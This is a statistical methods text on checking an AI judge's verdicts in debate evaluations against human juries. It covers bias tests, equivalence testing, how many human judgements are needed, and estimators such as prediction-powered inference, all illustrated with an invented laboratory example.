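In the example with 15% error, the juries would agree on 74.5% of debates, and the formula gives $e = 0.15$. The laboratory can then correct for the shift towards an even split by calculating $(0.64 - 0.15)/(1 - 2 \times 0.15) = 0.70$, the share of debates A deserves to win. This assumes that mistakes are equally likely on both sides and independent between juries. If a misleading speech fools both juries, they will agree on the wrong winner and the estimate of $e$ will be too low.

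Debates with known answers are a better check where they exist. The laboratory can also send disputed debates to a fresh jury that sees neither earlier verdict. It should also send them a random sample of the debates on which the model and the first jury agreed, because reviewing only disagreements misses every mistake the two share and tends to overstate the model's accuracy.

Warning jurors about rhetorical tricks may not help much. Liu and colleagues' participants reported biased debating in 55% of the rewritten debates, but also in 49% of the unrewritten ones.

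### Showing that a bias is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. None of the four kinds of rewriting in Liu and colleagues' study had a significant effect on its own, yet the estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. For wordier speeches, the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or a very large one.

To show that a bias is small, a laboratory needs an *equivalence test*. It first chooses a margin, $\Delta$, equal to its smallest bias of interest. The test then starts from the assumption that the shift is at least this large in one direction or the other, and the laboratory needs evidence against both possibilities:

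$$\frac{\hat{\delta} + \Delta}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\Delta - \hat{\delta}}{\text{SE}} > 1.645$$

Each inequality has its own one-sided test at the 5% level, and both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The table shows the results for three possible splits of the 57 discordant pairs, with a margin $\Delta$ of five points.

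| Discordant pairs for A and for B | Shift | McNemar's p | 90% interval | Within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 21 | 5.0 | 0.047 | 0.9 to 9.1 | No |
| 32 and 25 | 2.3 | 0.35 | −1.8 to 6.5 | No |
| 29 and 28 | 0.3 | 0.89 | −3.8 to 4.5 | Yes |

In the second row, McNemar's test finds no significant bias, but the data can't rule out a shift of more than five points. A laboratory could therefore mislead readers by accurately reporting "no bias detected". Only the third split would support a claim that the shift is smaller than five points.

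The laboratory must base the margin on the decision that depends on the verdicts, and should fix it before seeing the results. With a margin of ten points, even the actual split of 36 to 21 would pass. Each differential shift needs its own test and margin. With 150 debates in each group and a standard error of 5.0, even an estimated differential shift of exactly zero would not pass with a five-point margin, because the 90% interval would run from about −8 to 8.

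With enough jury verdicts, even a small shift can be statistically significant. Suppose that in 3,000 debates the model chose A against the jury 315 times and B against the jury 255 times. McNemar's test would give p = 0.01, but the shift would be two percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 3.3. The model would almost certainly lean towards A, but by less than the five points that matter to this laboratory.

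## How many human judgements are needed

In the invented example, the 300 jury verdicts put the overall shift between 0.1 and 9.9 points, a range too wide to act on. The laboratory could have predicted this before recruiting any jurors, using only the smallest shift that would matter and a rough estimate of how often the model and the juries would disagree.

### The smallest bias of interest

The model names A in 56% of debates, so a shift of six points would erase A's lead. A shift of five points would be enough to change the laboratory's choice, so five points is its *smallest bias of interest*.

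The number of human judgements needed depends on the decision the verdicts will inform. If system A had won 60% of the debates, its win rate would have had to fall by about ten points to put the two systems level, compared with only two points if it had won 52%. In a tournament, the relevant shift is the one that would close the gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking.

A sample size based on the shift that an earlier study found may be too small, because the true shift may be smaller. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter largely identical to a 2022 article by Lakens, warns that the true effect is unknown and that a badly performed calculation can produce an uninformative study. A laboratory that expected a ten-point shift would need about 150 debates to detect it. If the true shift were five points, those 150 debates would detect it only 29% of the time.

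### From a shift to a number of debates

The *power* of a study is the probability that it detects a bias of a stated size if that bias exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no bias.

Let $\psi$ be the share of discordant pairs, which is 0.19 in the example, and $\delta$ the true overall shift. With $n$ debates, McNemar's test gives a significant result when the estimated shift is larger than about $1.96\sqrt{\psi/n}$ in either direction. If the laboratory could repeat the study many times, its estimates would scatter around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{(\psi-\delta^2)/n}$. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, $\delta$ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

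$$\delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{\psi-\delta^2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table gives the number of debates for several shifts and shares of discordant pairs, rounded up to the next five.

| Discordant pairs | 10 points | 6 points | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
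| 10% | 80 | 220 | 315 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 19% | 150 | 415 | 595 | 1,655 | 3,730 |
| 30% | 235 | 655 | 940 | 2,615 | 5,885 |
| 40% | 315 | 870 | 1,255 | 3,490 | 7,850 |

Because $\delta^2$ is usually much smaller than $\psi$, the formula is close to $7.85\,\psi/\delta^2$. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the number of debates needed, and doubling the share of discordant pairs doubles it.

A five-point shift is harder to detect when more pairs are discordant, because the discordant pairs are then split more evenly. If 19% of pairs are discordant, a five-point shift means that 63% of the discordant pairs favour A. If 40% are discordant, only 56% of them do, and it takes many more discordant pairs to distinguish 56% from an even split.

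*The POWER Procedure*, from the manual for the statistics program SAS, attributes this formula to Connor (1987) and also gives a slightly more complicated one by Miettinen. For a five-point difference and 19% discordant pairs, Miettinen's formula gives 587 debates instead of 595. Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test*, compared several such formulas with exact calculations. Connor's was fairly accurate and usually gave a slightly larger sample than needed, whereas Miettinen's could give one that was slightly too small.

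The version of McNemar's test matters more. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports simulations in which the mid-p version needed at most three more pairs than the usual approximation. The exact version and the approximation with a continuity correction had considerably less power. By the formula above, a laboratory using the continuity correction would need about 635 debates instead of 595.

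The 80% target is a convention, and *Sample Size Justification* says it lacks a solid justification. Using it means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a shift that would change the laboratory's decision. Reducing that chance to one in ten takes 795 debates, a third more than the 80% target requires.

### What 300 debates can detect

With 300 debates and 19% discordant pairs, the power depends on the true shift:

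| True shift | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 12% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 5 points | 51% |
| 6 points | 67% |
| 10 points | 98% |

The study had roughly a 50% chance of detecting a five-point shift. For 80% power, the shift would have to be about seven points.

Small studies also overestimate the biases they detect. With 57 discordant pairs, the usual approximation gives a significant result only if the split is 36 to 21 or more uneven, which is an estimated shift of at least five points. If the true shift were three points, about one such study in five would still give a significant result, and its estimate would be five points or more. The laboratory's estimate of five points is the smallest that would be significant.

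When neither theory nor practice supplies a smallest effect of interest, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. For the laboratory's 300 debates, this would be about seven points at 80% power. But a seven-point shift is large enough to put B ahead of A. When a decision already determines which shifts matter, the smallest effect of interest shouldn't be based on the sample size the budget allows.

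### Other questions need other numbers

The next table applies the same reasoning to other goals, with 19% discordant pairs except in the last row.

| Goal | Debates |
|---|---|
| Detect an overall shift of 5 points | 595 |
| Detect a differential shift of 10 points between equal groups | 595 |
| Detect a differential shift of 5 points between equal groups | 2,380 |
| Show that the shift is under 5 points, if it is really zero | 650 |
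| Show that the shift is under 5 points, if it is really 2 | 1,300 |
| Estimate raw agreement to within 5 points | 240 |
| Estimate kappa to within 0.05 | 950 |
| Estimate kappa to within 0.05, with a heavy favourite | 5,100 |

A *differential shift* needs about four times as many debates as an overall shift of the same size. Each group contains half the debates, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. If one group has only a fifth of the debates, the factor rises from 4 to 6.25, unless the laboratory oversamples that group.

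For an equivalence test, Lakens gives a formula that assumes there is no true effect. In the notation used here, with a margin of $\Delta$ and 80% power, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

A margin of five points requires about 650 debates. This assumes that the model has no lean, which is optimistic because few judges have exactly none. If the true shift is two points, only three points separate it from the margin, and the number required doubles to about 1,300. With its 300 debates, the laboratory would have only a 27% chance of showing that a perfectly unbiased model was within five points.

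Estimating kappa takes more debates than estimating raw agreement to the same precision. When chance agreement is one half, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so an error of 2.5 percentage points in raw agreement becomes an error of 0.05 in kappa. The laboratory's kappa of 0.62 has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.71, which covers both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. In the contest with a heavy favourite, the interval around 0.29 is wider, from about 0.08 to 0.50, because B wins so few debates. For judges who give scores instead of naming a winner, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, derives a bound on the number of human labels needed to estimate an intraclass correlation.

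All these figures treat the debates as a sample from an endless supply. If the laboratory wants to know only what juries would have decided in its own 2,000 debates, it needs fewer, because judging all 2,000 would leave no sampling error at all. With $N$ debates on the list, the *finite-population correction* changes $n$ to

$$\frac{n}{1 + n/N}$$

The correction reduces the required sample from 595 debates to about 460, and from 2,380, which is more than the laboratory has, to about 1,090. It doesn't apply to claims about future debates, and a laboratory choosing between two systems usually cares about those.

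Testing for several biases requires still more debates. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each test at the 1% level. This raises the number of debates needed to detect a five-point overall shift from 595 to 885. Arawjo points out that such corrections are too strict when the tests share the same items and their results are correlated. For 30 items or more, the alternative is the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation.

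Making many comparisons requires more data, even with suitable corrections. Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small model that sorted support tickets, which makes 28 pairs of prompts. The corrected analysis ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of repeated samples with 20 tickets and in 97% with 80 tickets. A laboratory can avoid much of this extra data collection by naming in advance the one or two biases it will test and presenting anything else it finds as a lead for a later study.

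### From debates to hours

Rounding 595 up to 600 debates, with three jurors each, gives 1,800 judgements. Rahman and colleagues reported that a session took about 11 minutes on average. At that rate, the jurors would need

$$\frac{600 \times 3 \times 11}{60} = 330 \text{ hours}$$

The original 300 debates would take 165 hours. Twice that, 330 hours, would cost between £3,400 and £6,500 at the hourly rates that Carro and colleagues paid, before any fees or screening. Experts at $500 an hour would cost $165,000 for the same 330 hours.

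Eleven minutes is probably an overestimate for a juror who only reads. Rahman and colleagues' judges also questioned the debaters, and the average includes consultancy sessions. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 100 words in each of three turns, so a debate ran to about 600 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would finish in two and a half minutes. If each judgement took four minutes in all, the same 1,800 judgements would take 120 hours. Timing a few jurors on real transcripts will give a better figure than either study.

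Recruitment takes time too. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find 68 judges. They needed people with particular beliefs about COVID-19, so a laboratory with looser requirements could reject fewer candidates.

### Jurors who judge many debates

When jurors judge several debates each, the laboratory needs more debates for the same precision. If each jury judges $m$ debates, the laboratory has to multiply the number of debates by the *design effect*, the same factor as in cluster sampling,

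$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two debates with the same jury in the difference between the model's verdict and the jury's. Suppose that this correlation is 0.02. If each jury judges three debates, the 595 become about 620. With nine debates per jury they become 690, and with 30 they become 940.

Shuffling jurors between juries makes little difference, because each juror still casts as many votes. Uneven workloads reduce precision further, so a study that averages nine debates per juror is less precise if a few jurors judge 50 each. The laboratory can estimate $\rho$ from earlier data in which jurors judged several debates, but estimates from small studies are poor, so capping the number of debates per juror is safer.

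### How many jurors per debate, given the costs

Suppose that preparing a debate for jurors costs $c_d$ and each vote costs $c_v$. Preparation might include removing clues to the systems' identities and checking the transcript. With $k$ jurors on each of $n$ debates, the total cost is $n(c_d + kc_v)$. If the laboratory compares the model's verdict with the average vote, the variance of the estimated shift is

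$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between debates and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between jurors on the same debate. More jurors reduce only the second part. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_d}{c_v} \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

Both variances can be calculated from the disagreement rates in the example. Two jurors on the same jury disagree on 20% of debates, and $\sigma_w^2$ is half of that, or 0.10. The model and a single juror disagree on 21.7% of debates. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2$ and the square of the shift, which is small, from 0.217 leaves about 0.115 for $\sigma_b^2$.

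If preparing a debate takes as long as one vote, the formula gives 0.93 jurors per debate, so one juror is best. A second juror is worthwhile only if preparation takes longer than 2.3 votes, and a third only if it takes about as long as seven, or 77 minutes at 11 minutes a vote. Preparation is unlikely to take that long because the laboratory's transcripts already exist.

Using one juror per debate instead of three reduces the votes needed to detect a five-point shift from 1,785 to 680, and the time from 327 hours to about 125. It requires more debates, 680 instead of 595, because the model disagrees more often with a single juror than with a jury of three.

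The design with one juror per debate estimates the shift relative to individual votes instead of majorities, and it can't show how often jurors disagree with one another. A laboratory could roughly measure that disagreement by using one juror on 600 debates and adding two more on a random 100 of them. This would take 800 votes, or 147 hours, and have slightly less than 80% power to detect a five-point shift relative to individual votes.

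### Pilots

Before the study, the laboratory doesn't know the share of discordant pairs. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the equivalent quantity in medical tests. The share can't be smaller than the difference between the two judges' rates. Unless the judges tend to contradict each other, it can't be larger than the share expected if they judged independently. For a model that names A in 56% of debates and juries that name A in 51%, these limits are 5% and 50%. Detecting a five-point shift could then take anywhere from 155 to 1,565 debates.

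A pilot narrows this range. If juries judge 50 randomly drawn debates and differ from the model on ten, the 95% interval for the share of discordant pairs runs from 11% to 33%, so the study needs between 350 and 1,035 debates. A cautious laboratory would plan for a share above the pilot's 20%.

The same pilot gives almost no information about the shift, because its estimate has a standard error of about six points, so the laboratory should keep its smallest bias of interest in the formula rather than use that estimate. It can also count the pilot debates towards the full study if it planned to do so and doesn't change the judge or the instructions after the pilot.

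Early data from the study itself can serve as a larger pilot. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that compared two ways of diagnosing pancreatic cancer in the same patients, one of which added a PET/CT scan. The trial needed between 186 and 598 patients to test for the expected gain in detecting the disease, depending on how often the two methods agreed. The researchers therefore planned to recalculate the sample size partway through, and did so after 187 patients.

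Putting the interim figures directly into the sample-size formula gave 242 patients. McCray and colleagues reject this approach because it treats uncertain figures as exact and can combine figures that contradict each other. With slightly higher agreement at the interim point, the formula would have given −22 patients. They instead estimate agreement from all the interim data, while requiring the estimate to be compatible with the difference the trial aims to detect. In their simulations, the false-positive rate stayed stable and power was close to or above the target.

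The formula for debates can fail in a similar way. A five-point shift is possible only if the model and juries differ on at least 5% of debates, and even at that minimum the study needs 155 debates to detect it. But if they differed on only one of the first 50 debates, a share of 2%, the formula would give a sample size of about 60.

The laboratory can update its estimate of the share of discordant pairs without learning whether the disagreements favour A or B, if someone outside the team counts them and reports only the total. If 75 of the first 300 pairs were discordant instead of 57, the laboratory would raise its target from 595 debates to 785.

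### Checking results as they arrive

Testing for bias partway through is riskier than counting disagreements. Suppose the model has no bias and the laboratory runs McNemar's test at the 5% level after each fifth of the debates, stopping as soon as the result is significant. It will wrongly find a bias about 14% of the time, because each of the five tests can give a false positive. Even a laboratory that tests after 300 debates and, only if the result isn't significant, adds another 300 and tests again has a false-positive rate of about 8%.

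Clinical researchers solve this problem by setting stricter thresholds before a trial begins. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, a laboratory planning 600 debates could test once after 300 and stop only if p is below 0.005. Otherwise it would continue to 600 and require p below 0.048. The overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the study needs less than 1% more debates than one with a single test at the end.

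With 57 discordant pairs at the halfway point, this rule would stop the study only if the split were at least 40 to 17. The laboratory's split of 36 to 21 falls well short of that, so the study would continue. The strict early threshold suits this purpose because stopping early leaves few verdicts for other analyses and tends to overstate the shift.

A laboratory that never planned a second stage can treat its 300 debates as a pilot, draw about 600 of the remaining 1,700, and base the test on those alone. This wastes some information but keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. Adding debates to the original 300 until the p-value settles on one side of 0.05 would raise that rate.

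### What past studies could have detected

Few studies of debate have compared human and model verdicts debate by debate, but the formula gives the smallest overall shift that such a comparison would have detected with 80% power, given each study's human sample. The table lists these shifts in percentage points for two shares of discordant pairs, the example's 19% and the 32% that Rahman and colleagues found between people and GPT-4o.

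| Study | Human judgements | 19% discordant | 32% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, main experiment | 92 | 12.6 | 16.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, three experiments | 324 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

None of these samples was large enough to reliably detect a five-point shift, and the figures understate the smallest detectable shift because they assume that every judgement is independent. Rahman and colleagues' judges averaged 8.8 debates each. If two judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the smallest detectable shift would rise from 7.5 points to 8.8. Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by using a different person for each debate, but all their debates covered just ten topics. If judgements within a topic had a correlation of 0.02, their 324 judgements would be equivalent to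 about 200 independent ones, and their smallest detectable shift would rise from 8.8 points to 11.2.

Differences between groups in a model's shift would have been even harder to detect. Rahman and colleagues collected 232 debate sessions from people with mainstream views and 216 from sceptics. Even if every session were independent, the difference would have had to be about 15 points for the study to detect it reliably.

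These studies mainly tested whether a debate makes people more accurate, and the same formula applies to one person's answers before and after the debate. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, 23 of 92 people changed their answer. With that many changes, the experiment could reliably detect a gain of about 14 points, and accuracy rose by 16. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges changed their answer in 117 of 448 sessions, so the study could detect a gain of about 6.7 points, and accuracy rose by 6.9.

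Both gains are barely larger than the smallest the studies could reliably detect. We would expect this if some similar studies found smaller gains that were not statistically significant, so the published figures may be somewhat high.

### Rules of thumb

As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. These numbers are meant for correcting a model's results, where the model's own verdicts supply much of the information, and they are far too small for detecting a bias. Kim gives a formula for the correction case.

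With 30 debates and 19% discordant pairs, a laboratory can expect about six disagreements. McNemar's test is then significant only if all six go the same way, an estimated shift of 20 points. With 15 debates, it can expect about three disagreements, and even a split of three to nothing isn't significant. A test with 100 items, which is often enough to check whether a model can replace human raters, would reliably detect only shifts of about 12 points or more, twice what it takes to erase A's lead.

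## Correcting the model's results with the human verdicts

In the invented example, the juries' 51% is an unbiased but rough estimate of the share of all 2,000 debates that juries would give to A. The model's 56% has less random error, but it measures the model's decisions rather than the juries'. The laboratory can combine the two, using the juries' verdicts to keep the estimate unbiased and the model's to make it more precise. Kim describes this as changing the model's role from a substitute for human ratings to an aid. The laboratory can then use the model's verdicts without first settling whether the model is biased.

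### The difference estimator

As before, $M_i$ and $J_i$ are 1 when the model and the jury name A and 0 when they name B. The simplest combination takes the model's share over the whole list and subtracts the overall shift measured in the subsample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(M_i - J_i) = 0.56 - 0.05 = 0.51$$

If the laboratory drew the subsample at random, the model's verdicts cancel out on average, leaving the juries' share. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model makes the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in *Science* in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. Chaganty and colleagues had proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. With the automatic metrics of that time, it improved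 precision only as much as having about 10% more human labels would.

Here the result equals the juries' own 51%, because the model names A in 56% of both the subsample and the full list. Suppose the subsample had instead contained too many debates that the model gave to A, so that the model named A in 60% of it. If juries had named A at the same rates as before, both in debates the model gave to A and in those it gave to B, they would have named A in about 53.5% of that subsample. The difference estimator would then subtract four points, the gap between the model's 60% in the subsample and its 56% in the full list, giving 49.5%.

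That correction is too large, because juries only partly share the model's view. They name A in 78.6% of the debates the model gives to A and 15.9% of those it gives to B. Four extra debates in a hundred that the model gives to A therefore raise the juries' share by only 4 × 0.627 = 2.5 points. A later version, *PPI++*, allows for this with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} J_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} M_i\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(J, M)}{\text{Var}(M)}$$

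A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. The best weight, $\lambda^*$, is 0.154/0.246 = 0.63 in the example, so the estimate from the unlucky draw is 53.5 − 2.5 = 51%. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator based only on two-way verdicts like these can be more precise than the one with the best weight.

With the actual subsample, the standard error falls from 2.9 points for the juries alone to 2.4. The 95% interval for A's share narrows from 45.3–56.7% to 46.4–55.6%. It still includes 50%, so the laboratory can't say which system juries would favour, even though A is clearly ahead in the model's own verdicts.

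### Two-phase sampling and doubly robust estimation

Survey statisticians have long measured something cheap on every unit and something expensive on a random part, a design called *two-phase sampling*. Kim treats the debates without a jury verdict as missing data. One way to handle missing verdicts is to predict them, and another is to weight the observed verdicts by the inverse of their inclusion probabilities. A *doubly robust* estimator does both:

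$$\hat{\theta}_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(X_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{J_i - m(X_i)}{\pi_i}$$

Here $m(X_i)$ is the predicted probability that a jury would name A, based on any information available for every debate, and $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability, the chance that debate $i$ is in the subsample. The first term averages the predictions, and the second corrects that average using the prediction errors in the subsample. If the laboratory uses the model's verdict as the prediction and gives every debate the same inclusion probability, the formula reduces to the difference estimator.

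The name means that the estimate is valid in large samples if either the predictions or the inclusion probabilities are right. The laboratory set the probabilities itself, so poor predictions can make the estimate less precise but not invalid.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the methods are related. Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's verdict itself as the prediction of the human verdict. A better prediction is the rate at which people name A after each of the judge's verdicts, here 78.6% when the judge names A and 15.9% when it names B. Averaged over the list, these rates give 0.56 × 0.786 + 0.44 × 0.159 = 0.51. For two-way verdicts, this approach and PPI++ with the best weight are equally precise in large samples. For scores, the relation between the judge's scores and people's may be curved, and in the paper's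 simulations a flexible curve gave narrower intervals than a straight line.

The prediction can also use speech length, the model's confidence or a second model's verdict. With only 300 jury verdicts, it should stay simple, because a complicated prediction will fit chance patterns in the subsample.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

An older correction starts from the judge's error rates. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. The model's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of the juries' verdicts for A that it matches, 132/153 or 86.3%. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of their verdicts for B that it matches, 111/147 or 75.5%. If juries would give A a share $\theta$, the model's expected share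 is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The second term counts the debates that juries would give to B and the model gives to A. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.56 + 0.755 - 1}{0.755 + 0.863 - 1} = 0.51$$

The first of these equations also shows that the model's lean depends on how often juries favor A. With these error rates, the model would give A 43% of verdicts if juries gave it 30%, and 80% if juries gave it 90%. The model overstates A's share when the juries' figure is below about 64% and understates it when that figure is higher.

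Dividing by 0.618 corrects the share but also magnifies random error. The standard error is about 3.5 points, compared with 2.9 if the laboratory ignored the model and used only the human labels. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, this correction beats human labels alone only if the judge matches people on at least 85% of cases, assuming an even contest and equal error rates. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the formula's condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

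Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the unweighted difference estimator is more precise than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots, treating a random tenth of each set as the human sample. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the sensitivity and specificity correction, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

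### When the mix of debates changes

The less precise correction has an advantage when a laboratory wants to reuse old jury verdicts. Suppose A improves, and juries would now give it 70% of a new set of debates. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it gives A 67.7%. The laboratory then applies each correction using only the old 300 debates:

| Correction from the old subsample | Estimate of A's share |
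|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Difference estimator | 62.7% |
| PPI++ | 58.4% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 70.0% |

The difference estimator subtracts five points from the model's estimate of A's share, which is now already too low. PPI++ relies on juries still agreeing with 78.6% of the model's verdicts for A, but with a stronger A they would agree with 89%. Lee and colleagues simulated cases where the share of correct answers in the human sample differed from that in the test set, and only the correction by sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased.

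That result depends on constant error rates, which may not hold for a new pair of debaters. Suppose juries would split debates between two other systems, C and D, evenly. The model recognises C's wins as often as it recognised A's, but its specificity is 90% instead of 75.5%. It gives C 48.1% of the wins, close to the true 50%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates lowers it to 38%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Fiedler measured each judge's quality with *Youden's J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is the number the correction divides by. On biology questions, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better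 than guessing. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both systems gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive.

Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the values differ before sharing error rates. The interval for the difference must include zero, but that doesn't prove that sharing is safe. The check needs human labels for every system, which cancels much of the saving expected from sharing.

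If the error rates depend on something measurable, such as length, the laboratory can correct long and short debates separately and average the results, as Lee and colleagues suggest. If the jury judges a fresh random subsample of the new debates, the laboratory doesn't have to assume that anything stayed constant, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

### What the human verdicts are worth

The *effective sample size* is the number of human verdicts that would give the same precision alone. For PPI++ with the best weight, it is

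$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's and the juries' verdicts. In the example $\rho^2$ is about 0.39, so 300 jury verdicts are worth about 447. The table compares the methods, treating the 2,000 debates as a sample of those the systems could have.

| Estimate of A's share | Standard error | Equivalent jury verdicts |
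|---|---|---|
| Juries alone | 2.9 points | 300 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 3.5 points | 201 |
| Difference estimator | 2.6 points | 381 |
| PPI++ | 2.4 points | 447 |

The extra 147 verdicts improve the estimate of A's share, but they don't help McNemar's test, which can use only debates with both verdicts. The sample sizes for detecting a bias therefore stay the same.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a gain in precision. In the contest with the heavy favourite, the model and the juries agreed on 92% of debates, but $\rho^2$ was only 0.085. Adding 2,000 model verdicts to those 300 jury verdicts would give about the same precision as 323 jury verdicts alone.

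Arawjo recommends aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and says a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. These thresholds come from simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items, various numbers of human labels, several statistical tests and different kinds of judge error. For each combination, Arawjo calculated how many human labels alone would give the same power as the human labels and judge scores together. At 0.4, this took about 1.5 times as many human labels on average, and at 0.6 about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2, it took only 6% more in the worst case. For two-way verdicts, 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and 0.2 to about 0.43.

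The threshold of 0.4 is a judgement about when the gain justifies the extra work, so a value of 0.39 is no reason to discard the invented model's verdicts. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report for their judges imply a much lower $\rho^2$, roughly 0.02 to 0.2. Their human samples contained only 41 to 49 votes. A simple average of those votes would have had a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, and the PPI++ intervals were slightly wider, so the judges apparently added no precision.

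Arawjo's minimum of 30 human labels applies to each condition that needs its own corrected figure. If the laboratory wanted A's share on each of ten topics, its 300 debates would be just enough, with 30 per topic. Each topic's share would still have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so an estimate can meet the minimum and be imprecise.

In Arawjo's writing-tool example, the correction recovered the improvement that the judge's scores had hidden, and nobody had to identify the judge's length bias first. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected scores favoured the new version by 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

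### Planning how many humans to ask

Kim uses the same relation to plan a study. Suppose $n^*$ human ratings would be enough without a model. With $N$ model ratings, the number of human ratings needed is

$$n = \frac{N(1 - \rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

Kim writes $R^2$ for an estimate of $\rho^2$. With an $R^2$ of 0.7, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 model ratings match 200 human ratings alone. As the number of model ratings grows, the number of human ratings needed falls toward a floor of $n^*(1 - \rho^2)$, which is 60 here.

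An $R^2$ of 0.7 may be optimistic for debates. In the invented example, $R^2$ is 0.39, and 128 jury verdicts combined with the model's verdicts give the same precision as 200 jury verdicts alone. Matching the precision of 600 takes about 416, which saves 184 debates, or about 101 hours of jurors' time at 11 minutes a vote. Running the model on 20,000 debates instead of 2,000 would reduce the 416 only to about 372.

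The main risk is overestimating $R^2$ from a small or unrepresentative pilot. If a laboratory planned for an $R^2$ of 0.7 and collected 65 verdicts, but the true value was 0.39, those verdicts would be worth about 104 instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a conservatively low $R^2$ or calculating the sample size for a range of plausible values.

A laboratory can save a little more by asking people to judge fewer of the debates that the model predicts well. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 items form two equal strata with $R^2$ values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is again the precision of 200 human ratings. The smallest design that meets it uses 33 ratings in the first stratum and 61 in the second, a total of 94. Giving every item the same inclusion probability would take about 102. Kim compares the 94 with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of the ratings in the first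 stratum, where they are less useful.

If the human verdicts vary equally in two strata, the best inclusion probability in each is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% compared with equal inclusion probabilities when one stratum had an $R^2$ of 0.8 and the other 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, the savings were just over 2%.

This rule gives a more exact way to divide the juries for the earlier list of 1,600 easy and 400 contested debates, where the model matched juries 90% and 45% of the time. If the model and the juries each choose the two sides about equally often in each group, $R^2$ is 0.64 for the easy debates and 0.01 for the contested ones. To estimate A's share with 300 juries, it is then best to assign about 212 to easy debates and 88 to contested ones, a split between those of the two stratified designs considered earlier.

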